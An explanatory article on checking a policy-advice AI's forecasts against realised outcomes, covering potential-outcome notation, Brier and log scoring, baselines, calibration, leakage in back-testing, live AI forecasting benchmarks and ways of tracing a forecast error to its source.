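# Comparing predicted and realised outcomes to correct a policy-advice AI: how the evaluation loop works and which errors it misses

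## What a policy-advice AI forecasts, and what it means to check it

A policy-advice AI (an adviser, for short) forecasts the results of a government's policy options and recommends one of them. Each forecast is conditional, meaning it gives the outcome expected if the government adopts a particular policy. If the government keeps these forecasts, it can later compare the one for the policy it adopted with the realised outcome (what happened after adoption). It then scores the difference and uses the score to correct the adviser. The comparison is called a retrospective check, and the whole cycle is the evaluation loop.

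The loop is, to a fair extent, ordinary learning from experience. But policy advice compares adopted policies with alternatives that nobody adopted, and experience provides results only for the adopted ones.

A system of this kind ran in Swiss employment offices in 2005. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2007) describes a statistical model that used administrative records to predict how many months of stable employment each jobseeker would have in the next twelve. The model made one prediction for each of six to eight categories of programme, and one for no programme for now. It updated these predictions every two weeks and showed the caseworker which programmes had the best predicted outcomes. It was far simpler than a present-day language model, and it advised on individual people, whereas a ministry's adviser might deal with whole regions or laws. But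 it had the same structure, in that it made a forecast for each option and compared the forecasts to reach a recommendation.

### An adviser for 200 districts

In an invented example, an employment ministry can afford to run a job-coaching programme in 100 of the country's 200 districts. Half the districts have strong labour markets (type A), half have weak ones (type B), and all have about the same number of jobseekers. An adviser tells the ministry which 100 districts should get the coaching. The outcome is the share of a district's jobseekers who are in work after a year.

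For each district, the adviser makes two conditional forecasts, the share of people in work with coaching and the share without it, so 400 forecasts in all. Subtracting the second from the first gives the forecast policy effect, the number of percentage points that coaching is expected to add. If the ministry wants as many people in work as possible, the adviser should recommend the 100 districts where this effect is largest.

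An adviser can be wrong about the outcome under the policy the ministry adopts, the policy effect, or the recommendation, and it can get one of these wrong while getting another right. If e1 is the error in a district's forecast with coaching and e0 is the error in its forecast without coaching, each calculated as the forecast minus the truth, then the error in the forecast policy effect is e1 − e0.

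Suppose the adviser's forecasts are five points too high for every district, with or without coaching. Then e1 and e0 are both 5 and cancel, so every estimated effect is exactly right, and so is the recommendation. Now suppose e1 is 0 and e0 is 5. The forecasts for coached districts all match the outcomes, but the adviser understates the effect of coaching there by five points. The recommendation might still be right, because the same understatement everywhere does not change the ranking of the districts, though it might persuade the ministry to drop a programme that was worth its money. The list of 100 is wrong only when the errors differ enough between districts to move some districts across the cut-off.

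Behncke and colleagues make the same point about jobseekers: choosing a programme requires a precise estimate of the differences in employment between programmes, not of the employment levels themselves. They also distinguish profiling from targeting. A profiling system predicts only how a person would fare with no programme, and the employment service then gives the most intensive help to those at highest risk. A targeting system predicts the outcome under every programme. The United States has used profiling nationwide since 1994, ranking people who claim unemployment benefit by the probability that they will exhaust it. In the invented country, a profiling system would send the coaching to type B districts because they are weak, without estimating what coaching does there. That policy may be defensible on grounds of need, but the system doesn't forecast the policy's effect, however accurate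 its predictions are.

### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Statisticians have a notation for this. For a district u, let Y1(u) be the share of jobseekers in work after a year if the district gets coaching, and Y0(u) the share if it does not. These are the district's potential outcomes. The policy effect in that district is

Y1(u) − Y0(u).

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out this model, with different subscripts, and credits its application to causation to Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Once the ministry has decided, only one of the two values appears. If S(u) is 1 for a district with coaching and 0 for a district without, the ministry observes

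Y(u) = S(u) · Y1(u) + (1 − S(u)) · Y0(u),

and one of the two terms is always zero. The value that drops out is the counterfactual outcome, what would have happened under the policy the ministry did not adopt.

Nobody can observe both values on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth-grade pupil spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one and then takes a test, so only one of the two possible scores will ever exist. He compares this with someone flicking a light switch and seeing the room light up. We seem to know both outcomes there because we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark, but we couldn't assume that if the light had been going on and off by itself all morning. A district's labour market is much more like the faulty light, because employers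 open and close for reasons that have nothing to do with job coaching.

Policy effects can still be estimated. An analyst can assume that a district would have stayed as it was without the policy, or can estimate an average effect over many districts, using the average of Y1 from some and the average of Y0 from others. Holland says that both methods depend on assumptions that nobody can test directly. Rubin recommended randomising whenever possible, but considered carefully controlled non-randomised data a reasonable and often necessary substitute.

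Holland also insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "Coaching adds four points" is incomplete until we know whether the comparison is with no help at all, the existing job-centre service or a wage subsidy. If an adviser's record omits the alternative, nobody can check its effect forecast by any method.

The invented country has 400 potential outcomes. After a year the ministry will have seen 200 of them, Y1 in the 100 districts with coaching and Y0 in the 100 without, and can compare these with the matching forecasts. It will not have seen the policy effect in any district, or whether coaching a different 100 districts would have put more people in work. The ministry can therefore check only the outcome forecasts for the adopted policy directly, and must use inference to check the rest of the advice.

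### The loop in five steps

People do most of the work in the loop, and different people at different points.

1. Forecast. The adviser computes a forecast for every district under every option and recommends a list. An official stores all of it, with the date and the version of the adviser, before anyone decides.
2. Decision. The minister, or officials acting for the minister, choose the districts. They can follow the recommendation, follow part of it or ignore it.
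3. Outcome. A year passes, and the statistical office measures the share of jobseekers in work in each district.
4. Score. Evaluators compare each realised outcome with the forecast for the policy that the district actually got, using a rule they fixed before the results came in. It helps if they are not the people who built the adviser.
5. Correction. The developers change the adviser, for instance by retraining it on the new data or adjusting its forecasts. The ministry may instead restrict its use or withdraw it. The next round of forecasts then comes from whatever system is left.

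The freedom to ignore the advice in step 2 matters a lot in practice. In the Swiss pilot, Behncke and colleagues gave a random half of the regular caseworkers access to the predictions and left every decision to them. The caseworkers with access opened the predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 21 of these caseworkers (15%) never looked at any. Excluding Geneva, where hardly anyone used the system, the first programme a jobseeker entered within 90 days matched the system's top recommendation in 12% of cases, whether or not the caseworker had access to the predictions.

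The record from step 1 therefore has to include forecasts for the alternatives as well as for the recommended option. A forecast of what happens with coaching cannot be checked in a district that never got coaching. If the minister rejects the adviser's list, the evaluators need the forecasts for the list the minister chose instead. If the Swiss system had stored only its top recommendation and the forecast for it, evaluators would have had no forecast to compare with the outcome for nearly nine in ten jobseekers.

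Step 1 must also settle which measurement will count as the outcome. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British reform, made without an AI adviser, that shows why. From 2014, the Ministry of Justice handed part of the probation service to private companies on contracts that paid by results. It forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. In those data, the share of offenders who reoffended had fallen slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender had risen by 22%. An evaluator who chose the measure afterwards could have reported either a small success or a clear failure.

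### Whether the forecasts were right, and whether the tool helped

Most of the guidance governments have on evaluating AI is about whether introducing an AI tool improved anything, rather than whether its forecasts were accurate. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written to accompany the British Treasury's evaluation handbook, covers whether, how far, how and why an AI tool had its intended impacts. It suggests randomising which users get access to the tool, or when they get it. It explicitly excludes testing the AI system itself against technical benchmarks.

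In potential-outcomes terms, the tool is the policy in such an evaluation. The units might be officials or offices, Y1 is a unit's outcome with the tool, and Y0 is its outcome without it. When the ministry instead checks its adviser's forecasts, the policy is the coaching and the units are districts.

The Swiss pilot evaluated the tool, and its result is little evidence of how good the forecasts were. Caseworkers with access chose much the same programmes as caseworkers without it, and Behncke and colleagues found no clear effect on employment. Because caseworkers largely ignored the predictions, even excellent ones would have produced the same result. An office can also benefit from a tool whose forecasts are poor, for example because it saves analysts' time or makes them write down the alternatives. A trial of access provides evidence about the quality of the advice only when officials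 act on it. Even then, it tests the recommendations together, so a disappointing result would not show which forecasts were at fault.

### What governments use AI for now

Most of what governments did with AI in policy work in 2026 involved no forecast. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) surveys these uses. The British government says its Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses it to classify legislative material, and New Zealand's drafting office has tried it on explanatory notes to bills. Nesta, a British innovation charity, has built a tool that finds and synthesises policy evidence, and *What are the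 most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports a pilot with 40 users at the health department.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) divides the help that language models can give policymakers into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting. It does not list forecasting. Errors in the listed tasks can be hard to spot, but the material needed to check for them already exists. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes work in which researchers analysed 63 United Nations documents using four methods and could trace a language model's codes back to quotations in the texts. The ministry can't check a forecast about jobseekers against an existing text, so it has to wait the year to see what happens.

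Using AI to forecast the effects of policies is still mostly a proposal. The Tony Blair Institute has urged governments to use AI to test the probable consequences of decisions before committing to them, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). The OECD describes the use of AI in policy evaluation as limited, and says machine learning could predict what would have happened without a policy when there is no control group. As of October 2026, no government is known to publish a record comparing an AI system's policy forecasts with what later happened, though such a record may exist in an official register of AI tools or in a department's files.

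When researchers test AI systems on policy tasks, they often score them against something other than realised outcomes. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tests six language models on bills from the Romanian Senate, using the official explanatory memoranda as the standard of correctness. A high score means agreement with the reasons officials gave for a law, regardless of the law's effects. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) have a language model set policy in six simulated economies and score its choices by the simulated results. Those results are only as informative about real economies as the simulators are.

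*GPS-Bench* (2026) comes closest to a retrospective check. It argues that policy simulators, including newer ones built on language models, are rarely compared with actual events. It uses public records to reconstruct what was known before a past decision, then scores predictions of who acted, what they did and what impact followed. Predicted impacts can be scored this way only for policies that a government adopted, because the options it rejected have no recorded impact.

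## Carrying out a retrospective check

In the coaching example, the ministry can check 200 of the adviser's 400 forecasts, one per district, for the policy that district actually got. Computing the scores takes minutes. Officials have the harder task a year earlier of writing down the forecasts in a form that somebody can later mark right or wrong.

### The question, the record and the answer

A checkable forecast specifies a date, a measure, a population and a condition. "District 17 should benefit from coaching" is hard to mark wrong because it lacks these details. A checkable version would give the share of people on the district's unemployment register on 1 January who will be in paid work on 31 December if the district starts the coaching programme by 1 February. If the district doesn't start by then, evaluators leave the forecast unscored. The population matters because a district could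 count only the people who finished the coaching, which would probably raise the reported share in work without putting more people in jobs.

The ministry can ask for the share itself, or for the probability that it passes a threshold such as 50%. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a forecasting benchmark built on a strategy game, uses both kinds of question. For a quantity, the forecaster gives five quantiles, the values that the outcome has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below.

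An official then stores the forecast unaltered, with the date, the model version, the full prompt and any documents the adviser retrieved. A change to any of these can change the forecast, and a language model may give a different probability each time it runs the same prompt. The record should therefore include the probability the minister saw. Depositing a copy with the national audit office would make later edits easy to detect.

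The ministry also has to decide in advance who will declare the answer and from which edition of the statistics, because statistical offices revise their figures. If the first release puts district 17 at 49.6% and a revision puts it at 50.3%, the district reaches the threshold only in the revision. The first release allows an earlier check, and the revised one is usually more accurate. Either will do if the ministry picks it beforehand and keeps a copy. Old editions can be hard to find later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites Enron, the American energy company, which drastically changed its 1998 to 2001 earnings in 2002. Many data services no longer report the original figures.

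Whoever determines the actual outcomes will sometimes get one wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for software that looked up answers by web search. At that rate, the ministry's 200 cases would contain two to ten mistakes. The person checking for these mistakes should not know the forecasts, because they may be tempted to look harder when the adviser has done badly.

### Scoring five forecasts

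For five of the coached districts, the adviser has given the probability that at least 50% of each district's jobseekers will be in work after a year. It has also given an 80% interval for the share in work, from the 10% to the 90% quantile.

| District | Probability of reaching 50% | 80% interval | Realised share | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50–64% | 57% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
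| 2 | 0.8 | 48–62% | 52% | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 46–60% | 44% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 41–56% | 51% | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 38–52% | 47% | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Mean | | | | 0.188 | −0.534 |

Let p be the probability, and let y be 1 if the district reached the threshold and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

(p − y)²

and lower is better. The logarithmic score is

y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p),

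which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best possible value is 0.

The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If the adviser had given district 3 a probability of 0.99, its Brier score there would have risen from 0.49 to 0.98, while its log score would have fallen from −1.20 to −4.61. At a probability of 1, the log score would have been minus infinity. This heavier penalty is useful if false certainty would seriously harm the ministry, but it also lets one wrongly recorded outcome outweigh all the other forecasts. Paleka and colleagues show that when some recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster can get a better log score by avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1 than by reporting the true probability.

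With correct answers, both are proper scoring rules, meaning that an honest forecast earns the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. For the Brier score the proof is short. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5, lacks this property. It gives the adviser three out of five here, and would do so whether its 0.9 had been 0.51 or 0.99.

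For the intervals, with lower end l, upper end u and realised share x, coverage is

(number of cases with l ≤ x ≤ u) / (number of cases).

Four of the five shares fall inside, so coverage is 80%, exactly as it should be. But an adviser could also get 80% by giving four districts an interval from 0 to 100% and the fifth an absurdly narrow one. Evaluators can guard against this by charging for width as well. A standard score for an 80% interval is

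(u − l) + 10 × (distance by which x falls outside),

with lower scores better. District 3 scores 14 + 10 × 2 = 34, and an interval from 0 to 100% would score 100.

Even capable models can have very poor coverage. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of forecasts of civilisations' treasuries in their game. At the longest horizons, about half the outcomes fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast, when only 10% should have.

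### What to compare the score with

A mean Brier score of 0.188 is better than 0.25, but 0.25 is a very weak baseline because anyone can get it by answering 0.5 every time. If 60% of districts reached the threshold in past years, answering 0.6 every time gives 0.24 on these five districts.

A forecast of "no change" is often harder to beat. Suppose districts have stayed on the same side of the threshold from one year to the next about four times in five. An official with last year's table could give a probability of 0.8 to every district that reached 50% last year and 0.2 to every other district. If four of the five districts stay on the same side this year, the official scores 0.16 and beats the adviser. The official also has the better log score, −0.500 against −0.534. Five districts are far too few to show which is better, but if the gap held over all 200, the ministry would be better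 off using last year's table.

Evaluators can express the comparison as a skill score,

1 − (adviser's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

The adviser's skill is about 0.22 against the average of past cases and −0.18 against no change. The score of 0.188 alone does not show that the adviser did better than the first baseline and worse than the second.

Bare scores are even less informative when a set mixes different kinds of question. A forecaster who always answers with an event's true frequency b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for an even chance but only 0.0475 for a 5% event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no skill on the even-chance ones averages 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events who scores 0.15 on the even-chance ones averages about 0.1, and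 so looks better. A ministry that worries most about rare disasters, such as the closure of a district's largest employer, should score those forecasts separately.

Luck can also distort the results, because the districts share a national economy. An adviser that is overconfident about a boom will score well in every district if the boom comes. Paleka and colleagues note that the top performer among many forecasters may have won through this kind of overconfidence, and they recommend testing over several separate periods. Luck also makes it harder to judge the minister. Helzner (2026) argues in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because the outcome depends partly on events outside the decision maker's control.

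### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the adviser is well calibrated, about 70% of the districts to which it gives a 70% chance of reaching the threshold should reach it. Sharpness is how far the forecasts move from the average towards 0 or 1. An adviser can be calibrated without being sharp, and vice versa.

Paleka and colleagues use a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope, to illustrate how a better-calibrated forecast can be less useful. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred succeeds. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her forecast is clearly more useful, but its calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true and none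 of her 0.5% forecasts do.

The Brier score gets this right, and splitting it into parts shows why. The mean score equals

calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b),

where b is the overall frequency and resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of forecasts. In the conclave b(1 − b) is 0.0099. The forecaster who says 1% throughout has no calibration error and no resolution, so she scores 0.0099. The better-informed one loses about 0.0005 on calibration and gains 0.0019 on resolution, for a score of about 0.0085.

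Good calibration alone would not be enough for the employment ministry to choose its 100 districts. If the adviser gave every district the national average with coaching and the national average without it, its forecasts could be perfectly calibrated, but the predicted effect of coaching would be the same everywhere.

### Back-testing, and how the answers get in

A live check takes the ministry a year. Back-testing is much faster. Developers give the adviser only what was known at some past date, have it "forecast" events that have since happened, and score it the same day. They can try out many versions of an adviser this way. The difficulty is keeping out information from after the chosen date.

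The most obvious leak is the training data. An adviser built on a recent language model can hardly forecast the results of the British probation reform of 2014, because its training text almost certainly includes articles about how the reform turned out. The model needn't have memorised the answer for this to matter. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull on the honest forecast. If w is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1, the forecast becomes

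(1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

and its Brier score is (1 − w)² times the honest one. Take district 3, where the honest forecast was 0.7 and the answer was no. Half a pull moves the forecast to 0.35 and cuts the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.12. So half the leaked signal gives three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer.

They then planted leaks by training two copies of one model on the same text, except that one copy's documents stated how certain questions had turned out and the other's left this out. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth. This is a serious problem for a ministry, because leaks would inflate the adviser's score most on policies whose results surprised people.

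The usual safeguard is to test only on events after the model's training cut-off, but developers publish cut-offs as a guide for users and don't guarantee them. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 answered that it knew of no 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, because in October newspapers were discussing a visit. The release date is a firmer limit for the model itself, but a ministry that uses that limit can test only on outcomes since release. For a programme that takes a year to show results, a retrospective check would then save little or no waiting.

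Some auditors instead compare a model's scores before and after the cut-off, and treat a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie tried this on five leading models, using only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so that no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Scores alone cannot separate leakage from the fresher information that models legitimately have about events soon after their cut-off, and a model whose scores don't drop may still be affected by leakage.

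They offer two better tests. An auditor who knows the cut-off can look for a sudden jump in error there, which measures leakage only near that date. Or the auditor can compare the model with another that cannot have seen the answers but is otherwise affected by time in the same way. Such a model may be hard to find, and one that is too weak makes the leak look larger than it is. With these methods, they found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cut-off. In a separate test of five models whose scores had looked suspicious, they found no significant leakage, though for some the test could have missed an effect of nearly 0.1.

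An adviser that uses search can also find information from after the chosen date. Developers can restrict the search to pages dated earlier, but publishers update pages without changing the date on them. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result dated 14 January mentioned the prize. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. When they searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the pandemic.

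Developers can filter out pages that contain later information, but the filter will miss some. It also removes any misleading evidence those pages held at the time, which makes the task easier than it was then. Limiting the search to sources with reliable dates, or to a stored archive, is safer but gives the adviser less evidence. Correcting the search ranking requires an old or very simple search method, which may find much worse material.

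The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. But a forecaster who knows it is being marked in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, were easy for similar reasons. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because the news mostly covers things that happened. In one such set, weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right by exploiting shortcuts.

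If a ministry back-tests only on programmes with a published evaluation, it may leave out failures that ministers cancelled before anyone evaluated them. It can avoid this by listing the questions ministers were considering at the time and keeping only those for which evaluators could by now have confirmed the answer, whichever answer was right. That leaves fewer questions, and there may not have been many to begin with.

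Back-tests are still useful for discarding bad versions of an adviser with little effort. A version that predicts less accurately than a "no change" forecast, even though leaked information may have helped it, is unlikely to do better live. A good score is much weaker evidence of live performance, so a ministry should test the adviser on live questions before relying on it.

### AI forecasters on live questions

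There is now a good deal of live evidence about AI forecasters in general. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, uses questions whose answers are not yet known. According to Epoch AI, the market questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and the dataset questions come from databases such as FRED, a collection of economic statistics. The toughest human comparison group is superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

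In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, Cassi AI's, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

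The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute covers the time since then with a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to the age of the baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the facts behind this objection.

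The market questions also show how much the result depends on the baseline. Forecasters receive the current market price with these questions and could copy it. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August. Of these, 442 had scored worse than the market price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A ministry will rarely have a market price for the effect of coaching in district 17, so the dataset questions are probably a better guide to how well its adviser would perform.

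Metaculus runs a separate contest in which its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions. The score is 100 times the difference between the two sides' log scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In the separate Metaculus Cup, which ended in September, an AI won for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

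This is strong evidence that the best AI systems can forecast public events about as well as very good people, but it only partly applies to policy advice. The resolved questions on ForecastBench tend to have short horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes, but a coaching programme takes a year. More importantly, most live questions are about what will happen, whereas the ministry wants to know what a policy would change.

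Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not measure the effect of a policy. For example, the economy might be more likely to do badly if the opposition wins an election only because a bad economy helps the opposition win.

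The institute is using Freeciv, the strategy game behind ForecastBench-Sim, to study the difference. Researchers copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and continue both versions to see the outcome with and without the change. Lee and colleagues call their first interventions demonstrations and warn that skill in this simplified world may not carry over to one with adaptive, human-like opponents.

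## Tracing an error to its source

District 3 was the adviser's worst miss among the five districts scored earlier. The adviser's 80% interval for the share of jobseekers in work there ran from 46% to 60%, and the realised share was 44%. If the central forecast was the middle of that interval, 53%, the district fell nine points short. The developers can't tell from that gap alone what to correct. The economy may have been weaker, or coaching less effective, than the adviser assumed. The district may have delivered less coaching than it planned, or it may have had bad luck.

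### One miss in four parts

Suppose the adviser calculates its forecast as B + M·p. Here B is the share it expects to be in work without coaching, p is the number of coaching places the district plans per 100 jobseekers, and M is the number of points it expects each place to add. The outcome is b + m·d + c, where b and m are the true values, d is the number of places the district delivers, and c is chance. Call the outcome minus the forecast the surprise (it has the opposite sign to the errors e1 and e0). Then

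surprise = (b − B) + m(d − p) + (m − M)p + c.

For district 3, suppose the adviser assumes B = 47, M = 0.3 and p = 20, which gives the forecast of 53%. The true values are b = 43, m = 0.2, d = 10 and c = −1, which give 44%.

| Source | Term | Points in district 3 | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | b − B | −4 | Improve the economic forecast, or make one forecast for each state of the economy |
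| Implementation | m(d − p) | −2 | Improve delivery, or forecast how much the district will deliver |
| Policy effect | (m − M)p | −2 | Lower the assumed effect |
| Chance | c | −1 | None |

A wrong diagnosis can make the adviser stop recommending a programme that helps. The adviser predicted that coaching would add six points in district 3. If the developers blamed the whole nine-point miss on that estimate, they would revise it to minus three and conclude that coaching puts people out of work.

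The split between implementation and effect is partly a matter of convention. The district delivered fewer places than planned and each place did less than expected, and the overlap between these two errors can be counted as either. An equally valid formula uses M(d − p) for implementation and (m − M)d for the effect, which gives −3 and −1 instead of −2 and −2. *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers* (Gros, Liscai and Shamsfakhr, 2022) derives both versions for the effect of budget cuts on growth. Evaluators should choose a version before they see the results.

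In a real district, nobody knows all these values. Programme records can show how many places the district delivered, and economic statistics can show whether the economy did what the adviser assumed. Averaging over many districts reduces the effect of chance. If luck typically moves each district's share by four points, independently of the others, it moves the average of 100 districts by about 0.4 points, so chance alone would not plausibly explain an average shortfall of five points. The effect of a national recession does not average out, because it hits many districts at once.

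### Scoring only the cases where the assumptions held

Evaluators can reduce the influence of conditions and implementation by scoring only cases in which both turned out roughly as the forecaster assumed. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) did this for a hub that published nearly 1.8 million projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The hub released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, usually formed by combining two levels of each of two assumptions, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. Four to nine modelling teams projected outcomes under each scenario over the next 12 to 52 weeks.

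To decide which projections to score, the evaluators first dropped all the weeks after an unforeseen variant made up at least half of national infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For each remaining week, they compared the scenarios' assumptions about vaccination and variants with later data and kept the closest scenario, or two if the data didn't show which was closer. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

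New variants invalidated the assumptions in half the rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection period (median 16). The hub also took about five weeks to publish projections after setting the scenarios, which gave the scenarios more time to become outdated. Omicron arrived so fast that the hub cancelled one round before release.

In the surviving weeks, the 95% intervals of the hub's combined forecast contained 79% of the outcomes for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. The median single model's intervals contained only 40% to 42%. The combined forecast averaged the models' probability distributions after trimming the extremes, so its intervals were wider when the models disagreed. It ranked first in 19 of 42 comparisons, more often than any single model, and in the top three in 93% of them. It also scored 39% to 58% better than a forecast of no change, depending on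 the outcome.

Since the assumptions roughly held in these weeks, most of the gap between 79% and 95% probably comes from the models. Without the filter, an evaluator could easily have counted errors caused by variants that no scenario had included as model errors.

The separation was still incomplete, because even the closest of the four scenarios may have differed a lot from what happened. Some early scenarios included assumptions about restrictions and how well people would comply with them, and Howerton and colleagues found no data detailed enough to check these. If the models and the choice of scenarios had both been good, the closest scenarios should have scored best. They did in only 24 of the 42 comparisons, which suggests that the combined forecast was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

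The Delta wave of 2021 shows how hard the diagnosis can be. In two rounds, the scenarios covered the variant's true transmissibility, but the projections for that period were the worst of all. Likely reasons include vaccine protection waning faster than expected and people changing their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. An evaluator could classify these as wrong assumptions about conditions, or as faults in models that should have allowed for them.

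The employment ministry could apply a similar filter by scoring only districts that delivered at least nine-tenths of their planned places, and only in years when national unemployment stayed near the assumed rate. The filter would exclude many cases, and in a recession all of them. The remaining districts might also be unrepresentative. If the best-run job centres both deliver the most coaching and get the most out of it, coaching will look more effective in the filtered sample than it is elsewhere.

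### Re-running the forecast with the conditions that occurred

Evaluators can avoid discarding cases by entering the actual conditions into the old adviser and re-running its forecast. For district 3, they would enter the weaker economy and the ten places delivered. If the adviser correctly predicts how the economy affects jobs, its new forecast is 43 + 0.3 × 10 = 46%. The realised share was 44%, so conditions and implementation account for seven of the nine points, and error in the estimated effect and chance account for the other two. Howerton and colleagues suggest that re-running the epidemic models in this way might have been a better test of their calibration.

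A re-run requires the stored adviser and its inputs. The evaluators should update only conditions that the coaching in district 3 could not have changed. They can update the figure for world demand for the country's exports, for example. But the district's own unemployment rate is partly a result of the coaching, so entering it would come close to giving the adviser the outcome it is supposed to predict.

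Climate models have the longest record of checks of this kind. A projection of future warming depends on the model's physics and on an assumption about future emissions. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that a model with perfect physics would still have projected the wrong temperature if it had been run with an assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some models were.

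Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They did not re-run the old models. They compared warming with forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. For each model, and for the real climate, they calculated

3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

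where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is roughly how much warming a doubling would bring, and an error in the assumed emissions largely drops out of it.

Before adjusting for forcing, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. After the adjustment, 14 were. The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it actually did. Dividing out that error gives a rough estimate of warming per unit of forcing that is about a fifth too high, which was within the uncertainty.

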